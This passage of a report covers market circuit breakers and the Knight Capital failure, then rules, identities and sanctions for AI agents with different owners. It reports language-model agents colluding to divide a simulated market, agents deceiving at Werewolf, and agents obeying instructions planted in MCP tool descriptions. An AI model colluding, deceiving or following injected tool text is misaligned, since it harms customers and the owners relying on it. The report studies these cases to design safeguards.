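CME, which has an obvious interest in the question, disputed the regulators' emphasis on the fund. It pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It also argued that the futures market had absorbed orders better than the market for the largest S&P 500 fund, because futures prices moved within a much narrower range at the height of the crash. But IFM (2011), an education body for the futures industry, reports that between 2:45 and 2:50 E-Mini volume rose to eight times that of the S&P 500 fund, which most traders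 took as a sign that futures were driving share prices.

The share of volume is a poor measure of the program's effect, because fast traders were trading the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, among investors who meant to hold their positions, sellers sold over 80,000 contracts on balance and buyers bought about 50,000. The program sold about 35,000, more than the gap of 30,000 between them. But the program was not necessarily the only cause. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders.

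A trading halt triggered by price can limit harm even when nobody has identified the cause, so it does not depend on settling this dispute.

### Price bands for single shares

The SEC's first response, in June 2010, was a five-minute pause in any covered share whose price had changed by 10% within five minutes. This rule acted only after a bad trade had happened. Price bands, which replaced it from April 2013, prevent the trade. The LULD Plan, short for "limit up-limit down", sets them as follows:

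1. The reference price is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. A new average replaces it only if the two differ by at least 1%, and only after the old one has stood for 30 seconds.
2. The band extends a fixed percentage above and below the reference price. Trades outside it may not take place.
3. If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to the bottom of the band, the share enters a limit state. The same happens if the highest price that any buyer offers rises to the top.
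4. If traders execute or cancel all the orders at that limit within 15 seconds, normal trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange where the share is listed declares a five-minute pause for all exchanges.

The percentage is 5% for shares of large companies and some funds, and 10% for most others. Shares that closed at $3 or less the day before have wider bands. A large company's share with a reference price of $50 can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. If the average falls to $49.70, a change of only 0.6%, the band doesn't move. If it falls to $49.40, the band moves to between $46.93 and $51.87. For large companies, the band doubles in width during the last 25 minutes of the day.

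The 15 seconds help distinguish a brief shortage of buyers from a real change in value. If someone sells too many shares at once and the price falls to $47.50, bargain hunters may buy all the shares offered within a second or two. But if the company has just announced a large loss, sellers will keep offering shares at $47.50 and nobody will buy. The pause then gives traders time to find a new price.

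Because the reference price moves, a band limits how fast a share can fall more than how far. If a share trades at an even pace and loses 1% every minute, its price stays within about 4% of the reference price, so it can fall 18% in 20 minutes without touching a 5% band. If the insurer based a payment cap on its own recent average, the cap would have the same weakness, because a slow rise in wrong payments would raise the cap too.

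### August 24, 2015, and the cost of a bad reference price

On August 24, 2015, the Dow Jones index fell more than 1,000 points within minutes of the opening (Fortune, 2016). Price bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Trading in some shares paused repeatedly because it restarted at a price that soon hit another band.

One weakness of the plan was how it set the reference price for shares that opened without a trade. It used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which can be misleading when few people are trading. Suppose a share is worth $48, but the only buyer offers $30 and the only seller asks $50. The midpoint is $40, so a 5% band runs from $38 to $42 and blocks trades at $48.

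The exchanges changed the rules in stages. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) describes the main changes:

- In such cases, the reference price now comes from the previous day's close. Pauses fell significantly after this change.
- No exchange may resume trading after a pause until the listing exchange has held an auction, which gathers buyers and sellers in one place. If the auction cannot find a price within its permitted range, the exchange extends it and gradually widens the range.
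- The band no longer has double width in the first 15 minutes of the day. More than a fifth of all limit states and pauses had occurred in the five minutes after the band narrowed at 9:45, often because traders had not updated their quotes.

Past data suggested that the last change, narrower bands at the opening, could raise the number of shares entering a limit state in that period from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The exchanges expected a smaller number because traders would adjust their quotes. The SEC accepted the trade-off between making bands narrow enough to block trades at absurd prices and keeping them wide enough for traders to find the right price.

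The SEC made the bands permanent after a six-year trial. More than 90% of limit states had ended within five seconds, and there were fewer days with many cancelled trades in a single stock. One analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller companies' stocks than under the 2010 rule, but it covered the period before the reference price was corrected, so bad reference prices may explain the result.

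Limits can also conflict with one another. The SEC's *Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* includes an industry complaint that the rules for cancelling mistaken trades did not match the bands. A trade made inside the band could still be cancelled later. A firm that had bought shares and resold them could then have its purchase cancelled but remain bound by the sale. Firms gave this kind of uncertainty as one reason for withdrawing during the Flash Crash.

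### Market-wide halts and March 2020

Price bands apply to each stock separately. Halts for the whole US stock market were introduced in 1988, the year after the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6%, in a day. Their thresholds were fixed numbers of points, so they became stricter as the market rose. The halts were first triggered on October 27, 1997, when the Dow fell 554 points, which was only 7.2%. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*, the consensus was that the halt had been needless at best.

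The thresholds are now percentages. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the present rule, which compares the S&P 500 with its previous close:

| Fall from previous close | Index level if it closed at 6,000 | Effect on all US shares and share options |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
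| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 20% | 4,800 | No more trading that day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. Because the rule measures falls from the previous close, which stays fixed all day, it catches the slow falls that price bands miss. It did not halt trading during the Flash Crash, when the thresholds were higher.

The halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

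| Date | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The working group, made up of exchanges, a self-regulatory body and advisers from large trading and investment firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The halts may still have worked, because they are meant to give people time to think, and investors had good reason to believe that companies were worth less. But nobody can observe how those days would have gone without halts.

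The episode did expose a mismatch between the futures and stock markets. E-Mini futures trade overnight, and at the time they could not fall by more than 5% overnight. They hit that limit before three of the four halts, so their prices could not reflect how much further traders expected shares to fall. CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7%. After a halt during the day, it now reopens futures five minutes before shares, so that traders have a price to work from.

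On March 16, the halt began one second after the opening, before most of the 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. The group still advised against blocking early halts. It recommended a second, independent calculation of the index, since a wrong number could stop every exchange at once or fail to stop any. It also wanted more trading firms to practise halting and restarting every year.

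### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A known threshold can change how people trade before the market reaches it. Suppose the index is down 6.5% and an investor needs cash today. Another small fall would halt trading for 15 minutes and prevent the investor from selling, so selling now seems safer. If many investors reason this way, their sales cause the halt they fear. Economists call this the magnet effect.

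*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without trading halts. In the model, as prices approach the threshold that triggers a halt, they swing more sharply, trading surges and a halt becomes more likely. Market data supported these predictions. According to MIT Sloan, a halt in the model also generally lowers prices overall, but Chen and colleagues find that halts can leave investors better or worse off.

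Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found instead that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that prices stabilised afterwards. WFE's members operate the halts, so they have a stake in the findings. The evidence is also limited because three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, which left little ordinary trading in which a rush to trade before a halt could show up.

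The clearest failure is a rule China introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes when a main share index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both thresholds on January 4 and again on January 7, and regulators then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise prices, delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility. After the first halt, a further move of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to do so quickly. The US thresholds are six points apart.

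One limit can also strengthen another's pull on prices. Each Chinese share has a daily ceiling on how far its price may rise. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their ceilings during the market's collapse. By one measure, the ceiling's pull became six times as strong when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

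The design of the trigger may matter more than whether there is one. In the theoretical model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by price volatility causes less of a rush than one triggered by a price level. The insurer's hourly cap could also cause a rush. If repair companies' agents can see that the cap is nearly used up, each has a reason to submit its invoices early. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the running total private, or by paying invoices in order of urgency instead of arrival.

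### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading halts and price bands respond to price changes, so a firm can lose heavily without triggering them. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the software and did not test Power Peg again.

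In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and gave it the same software switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician installed the code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When trading began on August 1, orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending child orders.

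The router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. Staff had to watch the positions themselves, on a screen that did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. In the terms used for the insurer, Knight relied on an instruction to its employees when it needed a constraint on its router.

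In 37 of the 154 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the trading. In many of the others, Knight could buy and sell large amounts without moving the price enough to trigger a halt. A limit on Knight's own orders would have worked in all 154 stocks.

### Broker checks and kill functions

Such a limit was already compulsory. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that test orders before they leave. For each order, a broker's program has to ask roughly these questions:

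1. Is the price or size outside the limits for a single order?
2. Does the order look like a duplicate, or part of an erroneous burst over a short period?
3. Would it take the customer, or the broker as a whole, above a credit or capital threshold?

If any answer is yes, the program rejects the order. Suppose a broker sets a threshold of $10 million for a customer who already holds $7 million in shares and has unfilled orders for another $2 million. A new order for $1.5 million would bring the total to $10.5 million, so the program blocks it. A check that ignored the unfilled orders would count only $8.5 million and let it through. Some of Knight's position limits ignored unfilled orders in this way.

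The rule lets each broker set its own numerical limits, since the broker knows its customers and capital. It also requires an annual review and a certificate from the chief executive. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and found them satisfactory, but they mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. It fixed that fault without looking for similar ones.

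The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders that entered it, a simple control that would have caught Power Peg. A router that receives an order for 1,000 shares should never buy 1,001. This check works like a postcondition in an interface contract and doesn't require an estimate of normal daily trading.

The SEC (2013) settled its first enforcement action under the market access rule when Knight agreed to pay $12 million. The penalty was much smaller than Knight's trading loss, which had already given brokers a strong reason to install the controls. The rule matters more for harm that falls on people other than the broker, such as the worse prices some investors got that morning.

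The European Union wrote similar duties into MiFID II, a law on financial markets that has applied since January 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their algorithms before using them, limit the orders they send and monitor trading as it happens. They must also have a kill function that cancels all their unfilled orders at once, and they must assess their own systems every year. Exchanges have corresponding duties and must be able to halt trading.

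A kill function would have stopped Knight's losses from growing, but Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought. Someone would also have had to decide to use it, which an automatic capital threshold does not require. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they tried to repair it while it kept trading.

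### Overnight trading and AI models

US exchanges scheduled overnight trading to start on December 6, 2026, so that shares can trade 23 hours a day on weekdays. Overnight trading on existing private venues made up only 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), and analysts expect larger price swings at night than during the day.

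The daytime bands would work badly in these conditions, because a five-minute average means little when a share trades once an hour. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore sets fixed bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., based on the official close and the last sale of a standard lot by 7:45 p.m. The limits are generally 20% below the lower of these two prices and 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $50 and that last sale is at $54, it can trade overnight between $40 and $64.80.

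Trading does not pause automatically when a share hits a band at night. The listing exchange may halt a share at its discretion, and the halt lasts until the overnight session ends, when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present. The bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish their results early in the morning, and a band based on the previous day's prices would keep traders from reacting to them. The exchanges call these rules temporary and plan to propose permanent ones once they have data.

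Financial supervisors have begun to ask whether AI will make such limits more important. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take the same positions and then all sell during a crisis. It also considered the possibility that a model learns that market stress is profitable and acts to cause it. Checks under Rule 15c3-5 would not detect the first problem, because every firm could stay within its own limits, but a market-wide halt would at least interrupt the selling. AI agents in simulated markets have also colluded in ways that can keep prices steady, which neither safeguard would detect.

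### Conditions that AI agents mostly lack

US shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, which all apply the same limits. Central data processors calculate the daytime price bands and send them to everyone, and when the listing exchange declares a pause, the other exchanges must follow it. Without this arrangement, a halt at one venue would move trading elsewhere.

Crypto markets had no such arrangement on October 10, 2025, when President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. Within about a day, crypto exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had financed with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin loses the entire stake if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's program sells the position before that happens. Each forced sale lowers the price and brings the next trader closer to a forced sale.

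Some crypto exchanges reject orders priced too far from the market, but crypto exchanges had no common trading halt. If one exchange had stopped trading on its own, its customers would have been unable to exit their positions there while prices fell elsewhere. CME applies price limits to its bitcoin futures, but it had closed for the weekend before the worst of the fall. The stock market had closed for the day, so its halts did not apply either.

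AI agents are in a similar position when they deal with one another by email, through shared files or across many companies' services. Nobody can see or stop all their interactions. The owner of a shared service can still halt whatever passes through it, as the insurer can with its payment service.

Markets also have prices to monitor. A price is public, changes constantly and has a normal range, so a program can detect in a fraction of a second that the price has moved too far. Some interactions between agents produce similar numbers, such as requests per second or dollars paid per hour, but others do not. In the Australian government's example, agents tried to recover a contact list that had never existed, and no comparable number revealed the problem.

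Everyone who sends orders directly to a US exchange is a registered broker or works through one. The SEC therefore knew whom to investigate after Knight's failure, and could require a named executive to certify the controls. An AI agent that contacts the insurer may belong to a company the insurer has never heard of. Hadfield's proposed register of agents would fill this gap.

Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. They were able to cancel more than 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash because both sides of each trade had accepted rules that allowed it. The insurer has no such agreement with its claimants. If a repair company's agent and the payment agent together send $9,000 to the wrong account, the insurer can only ask for the money back.

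## Shared rules and sanctions for agents with different owners

The insurer cannot program a repair company's agent, so both owners have to accept the same rules before their agents deal with each other. Each owner also needs a reason to expect the other to follow the rules.

### Social laws for robots

Researchers worked on such rules long before language models existed. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind about a hundred mobile robots sharing a Stanford building, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could write code for all of them, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might do little else. They propose instead a social law, a rule such as "keep to the right" that designers fix before the robots run. Each programmer gives up some freedom and in return can rely on how the other robots will behave.

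They worked out the idea on a square grid, where robots receive destinations at random times and move one square per step. Their simplest law keeps every robot moving around one fixed loop through all the squares. Even blind robots cannot collide, because they all move in step. But on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot needs 9,999 steps to reach the square directly behind it.

A better law requires robots that can detect others one square away. It lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, with neighboring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and robots follow a stricter routine in the blocks between the streets. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no robots collide under this law, and that a trip that takes *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n* if the grid is large and the robots are few. A trip of 100 steps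 on the 100-by-100 grid would take at most roughly 300.

A stricter law makes other robots more predictable but leaves each robot fewer ways to reach its destination. A ban on all movement, for example, would prevent every collision but also keep every robot from arriving. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore call a law useful only if it leaves every agent a lawful plan for getting from any important state to any other, and that plan works whatever the other agents lawfully do.

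Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A program can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method of finding one stays fast in every case as the problem grows. The search is hard because each prohibition can make one plan safe and rule out another, so a designer cannot choose the prohibitions one at a time. If a law may permit or forbid each of 30 actions, there are more than a billion possible laws.

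The problem becomes manageable if an agent consists of separate parts that each depend on only a few laws. A robot's position, for example, depends on traffic rules but not on a rule about closing windows. Designers need to solve the problem only once, before the robots start, so the search can be slow. Where several laws would work, *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes choosing between them by minimality and simplicity.

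All these results assume that every agent obeys the rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz end by asking how vulnerable such a society is to agents that disobey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. For example, a robot that ignores the queue at a junction gets home sooner if the others keep waiting their turn.

### Electronic institutions

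One response is to enforce the rules where agents exchange messages, using software that researchers call an electronic institution. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, designers specify the roles that agents can take, the scenes in which they meet, the messages that each role may send and the transitions between scenes. The designers leave each agent's internal workings to its owner.

Suppose the insurer and its repair companies set up an institution for repair jobs. In the first scene, an agent in the repairer role may send a quote. Only an agent in the insurer role may approve it, and its approval opens the invoicing scene. The institution rejects any invoice that arrives earlier, whether it comes from a language model or a short script. ContrAgent's automaton enforces order in a similar way, but an owner installs it on their own agent, while the institution governs interactions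 between agents that belong to different owners.

An institution can block an early invoice because the order of messages is visible to it, but it cannot detect whether a repairer billed for a bumper that was never replaced. Rules against such false billing need sanctions, and sanctions depend on detecting breaches, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a persistent bottleneck in systems where nobody can observe everything.

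### One owner, several owners or no common rules

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Who sets common rules | Basis for trust | Example from the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The one owner | The owner knows where every agent came from | Triage, assessment and payment agents |
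| Federated governance | The participants together, or a platform | A shared framework vouches for participants | Agents of approved repair companies |
| Open environment | Nobody, apart from voluntary standards | Verification, or none | An unknown customer's agent that fills in the public claim form |

The insurer enters the open tier when it lets strangers' agents submit claims, even if its own agents stay the same, because an agent's abilities do not determine its tier.

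Reid and colleagues advise owners in open environments to treat every unknown agent as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems. They cite a test in which agents played the party game Werewolf and the deceivers won 70% of games, although the two sides are roughly evenly matched when competent people play. Owners can limit the danger by giving their agents narrow tasks and few tools, but those who want more versatile agents have to rely on standards that other owners have adopted voluntarily.

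### What a participation agreement must contain

The middle tier is based on a participation agreement, a set of rules that every organisation accepts before its agents may enter. Reid and colleagues compare it to international aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries work within one framework.

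An agreement between the insurer and its repair companies would need at least these parts:

| Part | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has a named owner whom others can verify | The platform operator, by refusing unidentified agents |
| Authorisation | Each owner limits what its agent may commit it to | The owner, and the platform if it checks the limit before a deal |
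| Logging | Each organisation signs a record of its agents' actions | The platform, by refusing unsigned messages |
| Attribution | The parties combine their records after a failure and divide liability by agreed rules | An arbitrator named in the agreement, or a court |
| Exclusion | The agreement states the grounds for suspension and the way back | The platform operator, or the members jointly |

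Authorisation is easy to get wrong. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The AWS outage of October 2025 began with the same kind of outdated check. AWS could repair its own records, but the buyer cannot cancel the deal alone, because the seller may already have shipped the servers. The agreement can require both agents to confirm the terms just before they commit, and can give owners a cooling-off period, though both measures also slow every honest deal.

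Cryptographically signed records help to settle disputes. Only the holder of a secret key can make such a signature, but anyone can verify it. If the repair company's agent billed $900 and the insurer paid $9,000, the signed messages show on whose side the number changed. A signature on "bumper replaced" proves only that the repair company has committed itself to that statement, not that anyone replaced the bumper.

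Enforcement also depends on who runs the shared environment. A platform can suspend an agent within seconds, but members of a mutual arrangement have to act together, and some may not want to lose a profitable partner. Owners cannot be relied on to report their own agents when they profit from a breach. Reid and colleagues note that collusion usually benefits the organisations whose agents collude, at the expense of customers, so the agreement has to make monitoring compulsory. The platform may also have a conflict of interest, because a marketplace that earns a percentage of every sale has a reason to overlook high prices.

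### What MCP and A2A govern

Two protocols already help agents from different developers work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents communicate with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, describes such protocols as necessary but not sufficient for cooperation between agents. Large markets of agents also need reliable ways to authenticate and bill participants.

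The protocols standardise how messages travel, but leave the parties to check whether a message is true and decide what follows from it. A repair company's agent could use A2A to send a technically valid invoice for a repair that never took place. Neither protocol provides for fining the company, expelling its agent or deciding who bears the loss, so the participation agreement should cover these matters.

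MCP has a similar gap with tools. Reid and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted instructions in the descriptions of tools on live MCP servers, and agents that read the descriptions often followed the instructions. Publishers can sign their tools, which lets an agent check who released a tool and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the publisher is honest.

### A market with published penalties

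Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared penalties to a written prohibition in simulated Cournot duopolies, where two firms each decide how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm could make two products.

An invented example shows why firms may be tempted to divide a market. Two firms can each make two products, and each product sells for $100 minus $1 for every unit of it on the market. One firm makes the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. If they compete, each makes about 23 units of its cheaper product and 13 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns $722 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and limits itself to 30 units, the price rises to $70 and each earns $900. The firms don't have to discuss this, because each can see from past rounds that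 it earns more by leaving one product to the other. Agents in Anthropic's pricing experiment likewise matched prices without a private channel.

In each round of the experiment, the language model running a firm saw up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities and profits, read its own earlier notes and chose the firm's output. There were six configurations. In three, both firms ran the same model, and in the other three they ran different ones. Each configuration played 15 times under each of three regimes, which gives 90 runs per regime:

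- **Ungoverned:** The firms had no rules and were told to maximise profit.
- **Constitutional:** The prompt also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output.
- **Institutional:** Published rules attached automatic penalties to signs of collusion.

The institutional rules take the form of a governance graph, a published map of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A case proceeds as follows:

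1. A program called the Oracle examines the public results. It looks for firms that change output in step, outputs that stay unusually similar, a product that one firm dominates, and a firm that specialises in one product. It applies fixed thresholds and uses no language model.
2. When the signs cross a threshold, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence.
3. The published policy selects a move for the firm, such as from "warning" to "fined".
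4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph permits the move, applies the penalty and adds an entry to a permanent log.
5. Both firms read about each other's standing before their next decision.

A warning costs the firm nothing. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, depending on the firm's record, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm is not allowed to produce anything for a fixed time, such as five rounds.

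The graph also includes ways for sanctions to end or be reduced. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm earns a credit after two rounds of improvement and can spend it to lower its fine by one level. It gets no relief while one firm still dominates a product, which is the case when the sum of the firms' squared market shares is above 0.65. A split of 75% to 25% is within that limit, at 0.625, while 80% to 20% exceeds it, at 0.68.

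Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state when such penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit. If *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected cost of the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, it is enough that:

*p* · *S* ≥ Δπ

In the invented market, collusion earns each firm an extra $178 per round. If each round is considered separately, a $315 fine (35% of $900) deters a firm only if the chance of being fined is more than 56%. A fine of the full $900 deters it when that chance is only 20%. Escalating fines can therefore make up for unreliable detection.

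### Results in six configurations

The experiment scored each run from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion. The score depends on how far specialisation and dominance exceed the level expected between competing firms. The mean score was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the written prohibition and 1.82 with penalties. With the prohibition, severe collusion still occurred in 44.4% of runs, against 50% without rules and 5.6% with penalties. The mean scores by configuration were:

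| Models running the two firms | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Penalties reduced collusion in every configuration. Under the prohibition, collusion fell when both firms ran Grok-4 Fast but rose when both ran GPT-5 Mini. Firms running different models colluded about as much as firms running the same one, so an owner cannot count on a variety of developers to keep a market competitive.

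The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself. Across the 90 institutional runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs passed without any action. The Controller granted only 30 credits, so firms seldom used this route back to good standing.

### How far the result carries

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their own design. They first tried several versions of the penalties and kept one that reduced severe collusion. They then fixed the settings and collected new runs for the comparison, so the result does not depend on picking lucky runs. The settings may still suit this market better than others.

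A more serious weakness is that the same two measures, dominance and specialisation, both trigger the penalties and determine the score. Firms could satisfy both measures and still overcharge customers. In the invented market, suppose each firm makes 15 units of each product. Neither firm dominates or specialises, so the score is 0, yet each product sells for $70 and each firm earns $750, more than it would by competing. The Oracle might detect that the outputs are suspiciously similar, but the score would not reflect this. Total profits were 16% lower under the penalties than with no rules, but fines also lower profits, so that figure does not show how much customers gained.

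The comparison with the written prohibition is also uneven. Firms in the institutional regime received a new notice each round with instructions to diversify their production and a report on their progress, while the prohibition never changed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better feedback rather than the fines. Runs with notices but no fines could separate the two effects.

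The simulated market was easy to police because it had only two firms, their output was public and neither could leave. A repair company's conduct is much harder to observe, which lowers *p*. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is narrow and that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. To prevent such gaming, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger secret for automatic stops that protect a shared resource, but secrecy makes it harder for an owner to contest a penalty. The insurer could publish the forbidden conduct and the fines but share the exact thresholds only with an auditor.

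The experiment is good evidence that automatic penalties can steer profit-seeking agents when their conduct is visible and they have to stay in the market. Agents on the open internet often meet neither condition.

### Sanctions on agents that can disappear

An agent may exist for a single job, and its owner can start another under a new name. Suppose a repair company's agent can gain $5,000 from a false invoice, and the insurer would respond by suspending the agent, costing it $20,000 in future work. If the agent can return the next day under a new $10 identity, the suspension costs its owner little more than $10.

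An owner can also use new identities to create false support. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one owner's agents could recommend one another, and a reputation system may count them as many satisfied customers.

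One response is to give each agent a **persistent identity**. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using a decentralised identifier, which points to a file containing the cryptographic keys for verifying the agent's signature on any platform. The agent can then collect verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about it. For example, a marketplace could certify that a repair company's agent has completed 200 jobs. The insurer can check the marketplace's signature without contacting it, but must still decide whether to trust the marketplace.

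An owner who has one lasting identifier can still create more. One type requires no registration, which makes it convenient for temporary agents but also for fraudsters. Tomašev and colleagues discuss proof of personhood, which limits each person to one credential, for example through an iris scan. This works for benefits meant for individuals, but not for the insurer, which has good reason to run 50 payment agents. A reputation system can instead link all 50 to the insurer and ignore the positive ratings they give one another.

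Cancelling a credential is also difficult. Reid and colleagues explain that, without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem, but long-running agents then have to renew them constantly.

**A deposit** works even if the agent vanishes. The repair company pays money to the platform before its agent joins and loses it if the agent breaks the rules. By the deterrence formula, if the platform detects one false invoice in four, the deposit must be at least $20,000 to deter a $5,000 fraud. A small repair shop may not have that much to spare. Whoever decides on forfeiture could also abuse that power, so the agreement needs a right of appeal.

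An owner is harder to replace than an agent, so the agreement can make the repair company liable for all its agents, whatever names they use. The company then has a reason to supervise them and correct faults. If it cannot afford to pay for the harm, a deposit can cover part of the shortfall.

### Google DeepMind's proposals for agent economies

Tomašev and colleagues apply these ideas to whole markets of agents. They distinguish designed economies from those that emerge by accident, and ask how permeable each one is, meaning how strongly events inside and outside it affect each other. They expect present trends to produce a large, accidental and highly permeable economy, in which a crash among agents could spread to everyone else.

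One proposed barrier is a separate currency for agents, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents on the repair platform trade early appointments for credits, and the platform converts no more than $100,000 worth into dollars per day. A runaway pricing loop like the booksellers' could produce absurd sums in credits, but the platform would convert at most $100,000 worth that day. The repairs still have to be paid for in dollars. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, and point out that no single actor controls how permeable the barrier is. If one company buys credits for dollars on the side, the platform's cap no longer limits the damage.

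Another proposal addresses unequal agents by giving every user the same number of credits to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. In one study that Tomašev and colleagues cite, more capable agents negotiated better deals for their users. The aim of equal credits, which comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that nobody should prefer another user's purchases and remaining credits to their own. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a better agent may still bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would need some other protection. Equal budgets also give people a reason to invent identities to get more credits, and Tomašev and colleagues see a use for proof of personhood in preventing this.

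Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators could enforce the rules by revoking an offender's credentials, and that the law might even ban transactions with unregistered agents. Programs they call oversight agents would watch for breaches, since people could not keep up. The paper does not test its designs or arguments in a working market, and most of the designs require somebody with the authority to issue and withdraw identities.

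Payment companies have that authority over their own networks. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. They think agents outside such networks need something like Let's Encrypt, the free automated service that helped make encrypted connections almost universal on the web. They suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to build it, but none had taken on the task.

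## Standards and laws for interacting AI agents
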